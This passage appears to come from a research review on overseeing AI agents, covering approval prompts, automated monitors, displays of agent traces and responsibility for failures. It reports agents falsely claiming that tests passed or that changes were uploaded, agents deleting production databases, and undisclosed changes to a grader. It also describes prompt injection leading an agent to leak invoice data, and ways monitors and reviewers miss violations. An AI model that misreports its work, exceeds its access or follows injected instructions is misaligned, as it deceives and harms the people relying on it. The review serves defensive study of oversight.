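Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

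With the model's checkpoints, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. Intermediate checks reduced task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased task time by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred one check at the end.

The exact positions of checkpoints may matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checkpoints at random, and the best of these was only slightly slower than the model's schedule. But every step within a task was equally reliable in those simulations. Position should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others, as in the five-step example.

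The test also used a deliberately unreliable agent, whose steps succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. But for a 16-step task whose steps each succeed 99% of the time, the model's best schedule is a single check at the end.

#### Time is not harm

The model minimizes time, so it treats every mistake as something the agent can redo. Suppose step 3 in the example is sending a contract to a client. The model's best schedule still has no check between steps 2 and 5, because it treats a contract sent to the wrong person as one more step to repeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions consider other factors, such as money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

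The model also assumes that checks find mistakes. In 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study, people failed to identify the mistake. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as a mistake. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but couldn't find the step where the problem began.

A missed mistake does extra damage at a checkpoint, because the model treats everything before a passed checkpoint as correct and nobody looks there again. In the example, the first two steps contain a mistake 51% of the time. Reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. If the person caught mistakes at that rate, about 31% of runs would continue with a mistake that the person had confirmed as correct.

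### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule takes harm and imperfect reviewers into account. Ask for review when

chance of a bad action × loss if it goes ahead × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of asking

The loss from a mistaken step should include only the harm nobody can undo and what it takes to undo the rest. The downsides of asking a person include the reviewer's time, the agent's delay and any harmless actions the reviewer wrongly refuses.

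Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of being bad and losing $10,000, so the expected loss is $10. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking a person is worth $10 × 0.136 = $1.36. If the person's time costs $60 an hour, $1.36 covers about 80 seconds, including the time to get back to what they were doing. At auto mode's 89% catch rate, review is worth $8.90. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the reviewer adds a small amount of text for the model to process on each tool call.

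A person who reviews what auto mode has already allowed adds much less. Auto mode misses 11% of the dangerous commands, which leaves an expected loss of about $1.10. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5.2%, so their review is worth about 6 cents. Someone who knows the system might catch far more, but even at a 60% catch rate, their review would be worth 66 cents, which is less than the cost of a minute of their time. If the possible loss were $1 million, the testers' review would be worth about $5.70 and the better reviewer's about $66. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

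#### Why each extra prompt costs more than it seems

The catch rate in the rule falls as the harness asks for approval more often. Reviewers develop approval fatigue, and each harmless prompt makes dangerous actions a smaller share of what they review, which makes those actions easier to miss. An extra prompt therefore makes all the others less useful.

Suppose a harness asks a person to approve 20 actions in a session, each with an expected loss of $10, and the person catches 15% of the bad ones. The prompts prevent an expected loss of 20 × $10 × 0.15 = $30. The company then adds ten prompts about minor actions, each with an expected loss of 10 cents, and the catch rate falls to 13%. All 30 prompts together now prevent a loss of $201 × 0.13, or about $26. The extra prompts have increased the company's expected losses by about $4, even before counting the time people spend answering them.

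The rule also needs to count related actions together. If an agent makes 100 payments of $100 instead of one payment of $10,000, asking a person about each one is worth about a cent, so the harness would never do it. A daily spending limit would fix this.

The chance that an action is bad is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can measure it for each tool call, so developers sort actions into broad categories and treat each category differently.

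### Tiers of control in Operator

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to use websites on a person's behalf, is a well-documented example. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Together with OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it describes these tiers above ordinary browsing:

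| Tier | What Operator did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Asked before finishing the action | Placing an order, sending an email |
| Takeover | Handed control to the user | Entering a password or card number |
| Watch mode | Paused if the user became inactive or left the page | Email websites |
| Refusal | Declined the task | Bank transfers, buying stocks, deciding on a job application |

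OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical requests. The model made 13 harmful mistakes, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were more serious: it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. It refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. These figures measure whether the agent asked or refused, not whether a person would have noticed a mistake. OpenAI also says that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. If the agent asks 92% of the time, people would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to achieve a 90% reduction. If they caught 59.6%,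 as Yan's most closely involved group did, the reduction would be about 55%.

Watch mode has a similar weakness. It could detect when the user left the page, but a user who stays there may still not be paying attention.

Refusal is the only tier that doesn't depend on the user's attention, but the agent can't help with the tasks it refuses. Takeover is a good compromise for passwords, because the user enters the password and Operator takes no screenshots of it.

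OpenAI folded Operator into a broader product in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this product as combining Operator's browsing with OpenAI's research agent, with access to a command line and users' connected accounts. OpenAI's newest personal agents, called dots, run continuously. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it can do by itself. They can also add their own rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. Users still approve some actions. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), a dot notices that a recently bought television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves.

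#### Letting an agent earn autonomy

Tiers can change over time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. They also cite guidance from Singapore's government that calls for approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior by the agent, and cases where the user has set a limit.

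Showing that an agent is reliable enough to act without approval takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is bad, a company would need to see about 3,000 in a row without a bad one. Those actions would have to resemble the ones the agent will take later, and the count would have to restart with each new model. Someone would also have to judge all 3,000 correctly. A reviewer who approves most of the dangerous actions they see will record them as successes, making the agent seem more reliable than it is.

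### The case for keeping people in security decisions

Dots and auto mode both give automated checks work that people used to do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people can't be removed from these decisions. They give five reasons:

1. **Requests are imprecise.** An automated reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, but "fix this bug" gives it little to compare with. A user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions" may even authorize an attack by accident.
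2. **Some information is missing.** No model, however capable, can work out a preference that the user never expressed. In one study that they cite, letting coding agents ask questions improved their success by up to 74%.
3. **An attacker can target the reviewer too.** If hidden instructions can fool the agent's model, they may also fool the model that guards it.
4. **Stating a limit is more reliable than guessing it.** A rule that allows reading only one folder is easy for software to enforce. A model asked whether reading some other file is "relevant" has to guess.
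5. **Companies have all made the same choice.** Developers working separately have kept people involved.

The last reason rests on a survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026, which also covered 59 research papers:

| Method | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 15 | 5 |
| Written rules and policies | 14 | 13 |
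| Labels on data showing whether to trust it | 0 | 8 |
| A model that checks actions against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

Researchers had therefore published most about written policies and the two methods that no product used. But Wang, Li and Tian don't think the popular methods work well. They describe users clicking through dozens of prompts for one task and widening permissions with every "always allow". Only two of the systems they found had a way to narrow permissions again. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they attribute to settings that gave the agent write access to production during development work.

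They also argue that people will still be needed as models improve, because a better model still lacks information the user never gave it, and using one model to guard another remains circular however capable both become.

### What auto mode's adoption changes

Three months after the paper appeared, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Auto mode's reviewer checks each action against what the user authorized, which is very close to the method that no product in the survey used. Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview on March 24, before the survey's cutoff, so the April figure of zero is correct only if previews are excluded. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

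The argument from industry practice is therefore much weaker. Industry practice was never strong evidence of safety, since companies also choose approval prompts because they are easy to build. The narrower claim that no product relies on a model alone still holds for auto mode, which applies fixed rules before the reviewer and hands control to a person after repeated blocks.

The points about imprecise requests and missing information are much better supported. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent, and reviewers did much better once Yang, Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating its limits. But a person can supply that sentence once, before the agent starts, so the evidence shows that the reviewer needs information from a person, not that a person should approve each action.

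Attackers can target automated reviewers, as the attack on auto mode reported by Johann Rehberger shows. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping outside text away from the reviewer, as Anthropic does. People can be attacked too, through misleading summaries or a flood of harmless requests. The risk of attack is therefore a better argument for sandboxes and fixed rules, which can't be persuaded to make an exception, than for approval prompts.

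Approving an action can show much less about what a person wants than writing a rule does, and the argument for direct statements leaves out this difference. A person who limits an agent to one folder has expressed what they want. If they then click "approve" on a command they haven't read, they have expressed very little, but the harness still treats the click as consent.

#### Authority and checking

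These arguments are easier to weigh if we separate a person's authority from the job of checking. Authority means setting the goal, drawing the limits and granting exceptions, while checking means comparing each action with those limits. Only the user can decide what they want, so authority has to stay with people. Checking can go to whichever reviewer does it best, human or automated. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer was better by a wide margin at checking clearly dangerous commands.

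In a case from inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because it didn't match the request. Since the person had specified "read-only", they didn't have to inspect the role themselves. Auto mode is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

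Some limits become clear only during the work. An agent clearing out old branches might find one that holds a colleague's unfinished code. Whether to delete it depends on what the user, and perhaps the colleague, wants, so the agent should stop and ask. Such questions come up far less often than requests to approve a command, and the user is the right person to answer them.

People can also use their authority carelessly. Many Claude Code users have written rules that allow almost any command, which leaves little to check the agent's actions against. Wang, Li and Tian suggest having a model draft narrower rules for the user to edit, and cite a system that predicts users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often those users approved. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so always predicting "approve" would be right 97% of the time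 for them. A system that learned from those decisions would also learn to approve the dangerous commands that people let through. Drafting the rules from the task instead, with permissions that expire when it ends, would avoid copying those habits.

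## Showing people what an agent plans, does and has done

People can direct an agent or check its work only if they can see what it is doing. Few people will read a full trace, and a summary, though quick to read, may leave out an error. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed real coding sessions in which the agent typically took 59 actions and then made four claims about its work in a closing message.

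According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a person asked for approval in the middle of a session has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, earlier actions and current state, and today's interfaces do little to help.

### Situation awareness

As Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, people who oversee agents need situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who studied the out-of-the-loop problem with Esin Kiris, described it in 1995 as having three parts. For someone watching the agent at PocketOS, they would have been:

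1. **Perceiving** what is happening. The agent is about to delete a storage volume.
2. **Understanding** what it means. The volume holds the live database, not a test copy.
3. **Projecting** what will follow. Car-rental businesses will lose their bookings.

A prompt that shows only the delete command helps people perceive the action. But people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment lost understanding, so a display that only adds facts may not be enough.

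### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets people see and change an agent's work before, during and after a task. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the example of an employee booking a shuttle to work:

1. **Plan.** The agent lists its steps in plain language, after asking a question if the request is unclear. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, then accepts the plan. The agent does not start the task until then.
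2. **Shared browser.** The employee watches the agent work in a live browser window, takes over to pick a different seat, and hands control back. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to try other ways first.
3. **Approval.** The agent asks before completing the booking. Developers decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Uploading a file always does and scrolling never does. For a click, which could do almost anything, a language model decides whether to ask.
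4. **Final check.** The agent presents its result. The employee can open the record of each step, or ask follow-up questions, to confirm that it booked the right shuttle.

Magentic-UI's plan helps the employee predict what the agent will do, and its live browser helps them see what it is doing. The employee still has to do most of the interpretation, such as working out whether a price or date on the screen is the right one.

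A plan also lets people add knowledge the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to find a charger for a Microsoft laptop may plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step before the agent begins.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of such help by having a language model play the user on 162 research questions. They gave the model a human-written plan for solving each question and told it to guide the agent without revealing the answer. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But in 18% of tasks the simulated user supplied the final answer, which could account for much of the gain. The experiment is also weak evidence of whether a person would notice a mistake, because the simulated user always pays attention.

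Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted the option to suggest something else, as well as to approve or refuse. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of using it.

### Whether editing a plan improves trust

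*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge a plan more critically after working on it, in a study with 248 people and a simulated assistant. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

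The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Trust was well placed if a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| What participants could change | Trust in the plan was well placed | Task ended correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 54% |
| The actions | 50% | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 56% |

Half of the original plans had flaws, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%. Participants came close to doing that. Depending on the task and group, their trust was well placed 75% to 97% of the time when the original plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% of the time when it was flawed.

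Editing helped with some plans and harmed others. The currency plan put two trades into one step, so the assistant made only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also damaged correct plans. On the alarm task, those who could edit the plan got a correct result less often. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort.

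Correcting actions helped most with the trip task, where success rose from 6% or less to 22% or more. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake that a person could not have predicted from reading the plan alone.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and participants had to learn formatting rules, such as putting only one action in each main step. Plain-language plans may therefore avoid some of the damage from editing. The formatting rules are less likely to explain the misplaced trust, because people who never edited a plan showed it too.

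Plans seem better for telling an agent what to do than for finding its mistakes. Magentic-UI's users mostly changed plans to suit their preferences, which doesn't show that they could spot a flaw in a plan that looks sensible.

### Finding errors in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used Magentic-UI to study how well people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

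The researchers began with the ordinary trace, which contains a description of every action, along with summaries and screenshots. (This appears to be the Magentic-UI paper's user study, because both papers quote the same participants.) One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, though the browser showed two.

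Next, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct:

| Display | Content | Wrong answers that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% |

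The displays were paired with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. But people's reasons for missing errors support it, since they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right websites in the right order, but it may not show that the agent misread a price on one of them.

The specification starts from what a correct answer needs. It also lists assumptions, such as that a membership price includes no guests, which helps with understanding. Participants took longer to review it, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for the other two. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

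#### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new design. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so

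(229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 = −0.67

A small correction for sample size changes this to −0.65. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
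| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new design may not be faster, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a medium-sized decline.

With the new design, people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly instead of 35. The published averages also imply that the new design did not help people catch more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. The two extra correct judgments came from people accepting more of the correct answers.

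The extra confidence may have come from the checklist. A green check mark meant that the agent's trace listed a requirement as met, even if the trace was wrong. People who had checked the arithmetic or matched a screenshot to the text could also feel that they had checked the whole answer when they had missed an error elsewhere. The reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* were similarly confident about code with defects they had missed.

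### When a permitted action completes a forbidden task

Sometimes an action looks harmless unless the person approving it knows what came before. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
2. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
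3. The agent asks for permission to email report.csv to the auditor.

Emailing a file to an auditor can break a user's restriction because of what the agent put in the file earlier, even if the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the request itself, such as an email to a forbidden address.

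Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

- **Restate what the user wanted.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so nobody has to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** It gives the real tool, file and recipient from the harness's records, and the system checks again if any of them change after approval.
- **Combine the steps into a consequence.** It states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
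- **Make every claim checkable.** It links the statement to the recorded events behind it and shows missing evidence as missing.

The combined statement helps with understanding and projecting, but the user still has to decide whether the action breaks the rule.

#### More information or better organization

Hossain and colleagues tested the design with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made a decision about each of six harmless and six unsafe requests.

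| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With the restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence-oriented screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The full log and the consequence-oriented screen contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were organized. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the consequence-oriented screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organization may have had no effect.

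Almost three-quarters of the total drop, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people more information. That is a good reason to include the restriction and the relevant history in an approval request, even if a company doesn't adopt the rest of the design. At the median speeds, however, 20 decisions would take about 11 minutes with the new screen, compared with five and a half with an ordinary prompt.

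The new screen did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. A single sentence may leave out too much when data has passed through several files.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work, where unsafe requests are rarer and approval fatigue sets in. Even so, people using the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

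#### The monitor behind the screen

Participants in the study saw correct statements about consequences, but in real use software would have to work out those consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actions and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as derived from everything that went into it, much like the combined labels in information-flow control. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

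In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). It missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Without its memory of earlier steps, the monitor caught only 16 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. For an agent using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks (83.3%), down from 104 (86.7%). When the monitor had only partial records and also blocked every "unknown", the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7%. The attacks followed scripts, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

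These results suggest that a monitor should block clear violations instead of asking people about them. Even with correct information, people refused only 75.8% of unsafe requests. If the monitor finds 89.2% of violations, and people refuse 75.8% of those but none of the ones it misses, together they stop about 68%. Blocking everything the monitor identifies as a violation would stop 89.2%. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the "unknown" cases and explaining what evidence is missing.

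### Agents' reports on their own work

Many people read only the agent's closing message and never open the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions, most of them from Claude Code. On average, a message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete message is a weak warning sign.

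The figure of one in eleven overstates the problem, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated the login page" counted as one action even if it took ten edits. With four claims and 59 actions, a message could cover at most about 7% of the actions. Users also don't want a report that lists every file the agent opened. It matters more whether the report leaves out something the user needed to know, which this percentage doesn't measure.

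Some false claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. A reader who believes these claims has a false picture of the current state and will base predictions on it.

It is hard to say how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check claims against the log, and a person then checked 99 of them. The model labelled 67% of those 99 claims as supported, but the person found support for only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall count.

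They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done. Their measure compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that any particular statement was false. But a user who approved the plan has little reason to look further if the report seems to match it.

One remedy is to link each of the agent's claims to evidence in the log. The claim "All tests pass" should link to a test run and its result. If there is no such run, the interface can mark the claim as unverified.

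### Choices the agent never mentioned

Links can support the claims an agent makes, but they don't help when it leaves out an important choice. Suppose an agent is building a program that grades answers, and makes it accept answers with a similar meaning although the user wanted exact matches. The existing tests may still pass, but the scores now mean something different.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a second model could point users to such choices. They took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something, removed everything from the objection onward, and asked eight models to find the choice that the user had objected to. Given the original record, the models pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence in 50.5% of sessions on average. When software first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, the average rose to 56.4%, and every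 model improved.

Pointing to the right place is useful, but the models found no relevant evidence in more than 40% of sessions. Every session contained something the user objected to, so these figures don't measure how often a model would raise needless concerns.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex for five research tasks. In one, test data had leaked into a model's training and inflated its score. With the added review, Codex traced the leak, told the user and rejected the apparent improvement. In another, a check of an online service had passed by using a saved response instead of contacting the service. Without the review, Codex had disclosed neither problem. Five examples are too few to establish how reliable such a review is.

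#### Showing choices while the agent works

A user who learns of an agent's choice early may be able to stop the agent before it builds on that choice. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel designed for the minutes people spend waiting for an agent. Sidecar lists decisions that the user's request did not specify and suggests ideas to explore. For an agent building a potluck planner, it might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes.

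Sixteen people tried an agent with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs, compared with 35% without it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how involved they felt rose from 3.5 to 5, but mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions it had made that they didn't want. The study did not measure whether people caught more errors overall, and some participants paid more attention to Sidecar's panel than to the agent's code.

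Which choices matter also depends on the person. A designer who couldn't code had no use for a note about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent got its font and spacing. A panel that listed every unstated choice would be another trace too long to read.

### Making people think before they accept

Better information helps only if people think about it. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person reason before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name another possible illness before settling on a diagnosis, and a person using an AI system might have to give their own answer before seeing the system's.

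In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. But people tended to perform better with designs they liked less, so a company that chose a design by user preference might pick a less effective one. The benefit of cognitive forcing was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

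Cognitive forcing doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Forcing people to think may therefore work better if the evidence they need is easy to find.

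In the invoice example, the approve button could stay disabled until the user answers "What may the auditor receive?" and "What is in this file?" If answering takes 15 seconds, the questions add 25 minutes a day for 100 actions, but only one minute for four. They therefore make sense only for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

The questions also have to depend on the action. If a box always asked users to type "I have checked this", they would soon do it out of habit, like Bainbridge's plant operators writing down instrument readings. Asking them to name the data in the attachment at least makes them look at where it came from.

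## What a person needs in order to oversee an agent, and who answers for failures

A clear display is no use to a supervisor who can't stop the agent or is half asleep. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have to do that. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
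- *Epistemic access*: they know enough to see that a risk is near and what would avert it. They don't need to know everything.
- *Self-control*: they can choose an action and carry it out, so they have to be awake, attentive and free to act.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On this account, someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with the risk, and will also be effective if they have fitting intentions. A person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is therefore a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame.

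The conditions are more useful for explaining why a role fails than for proving that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough, because that depends on the situation. But without a set threshold, whenever a reviewer misses a danger, someone can say afterward that the reviewer didn't know enough.

### Three people with the job

A developer clicking through permission prompts has causal power, because the harness won't run the command until they answer. Their knowledge is less complete, since it can be hard to tell what a command will do, and approval fatigue weakens their self-control. The developer may also have a conflict of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to check a hiring system for unfairness but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates. A developer waiting for the agent to finish has a similar reason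 to approve its commands.

If a night-shift operator watches thirty agents in turn for two minutes each, every agent runs unwatched for 58 minutes at a time. Even with a working stop button for each agent, the operator can't stop anything that starts and finishes in that gap. Self-control is also a problem, because the job may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore links the four conditions to how employers design the work, including whether it is stimulating and gives the overseer some autonomy.

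A manager who signs off a weekly report has time to think, but can no longer undo most of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent deletes things at an even rate through the week and each deletion can be reversed for 48 hours. When the report arrives, the manager can reverse only two-sevenths of the deletions, or about 29%. The manager has more control over the following week, when they can narrow the agent's permissions or withdraw the agent. To do this well, they need evidence beyond the agent's own summary, such as a random sample of traces that someone else has checked.

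The developer needs fewer and clearer prompts, the operator needs fewer agents or automatic pauses, and the manager needs independent evidence. Telling them to be more careful may not help, because their intentions may already be fine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame for something they could barely control. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the people behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

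One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but kept the reactor running.

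Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission described wider failings at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. By the test that Sterz and colleagues propose, the operators had the power to change the outcome but not the knowledge to use that power well.

Approval prompts could create the same pattern with agents. If Cursor had shown someone at PocketOS the raw delete request and that person had clicked "approve", the database would still have been deleted, for the same reasons. But the log would have shown that a person approved the deletion, and accounts of the incident would probably have blamed that person for being careless.

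Operators are sometimes at fault. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had done too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

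Overseers may sense when their role gives them no real choice. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These feelings don't determine who is responsible, but someone who feels like a bystander may also be slower to step in.

### Tracking and tracing

Elish warns against blaming the nearest person, but her idea doesn't settle who should answer instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to work that out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. "Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported it without agreeing on what it meant. The two philosophers argue that being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, since a person may just press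 a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. In one example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

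A developer can test whether an agent is tracking the user's reasons by changing a fact the user would care about. For the request to "clean up old branches", the developer could run the task twice, the second time with a colleague's unfinished work on one of the branches. If the agent deletes that branch both times, it isn't tracking the user's reasons, even if the first run looked perfect.

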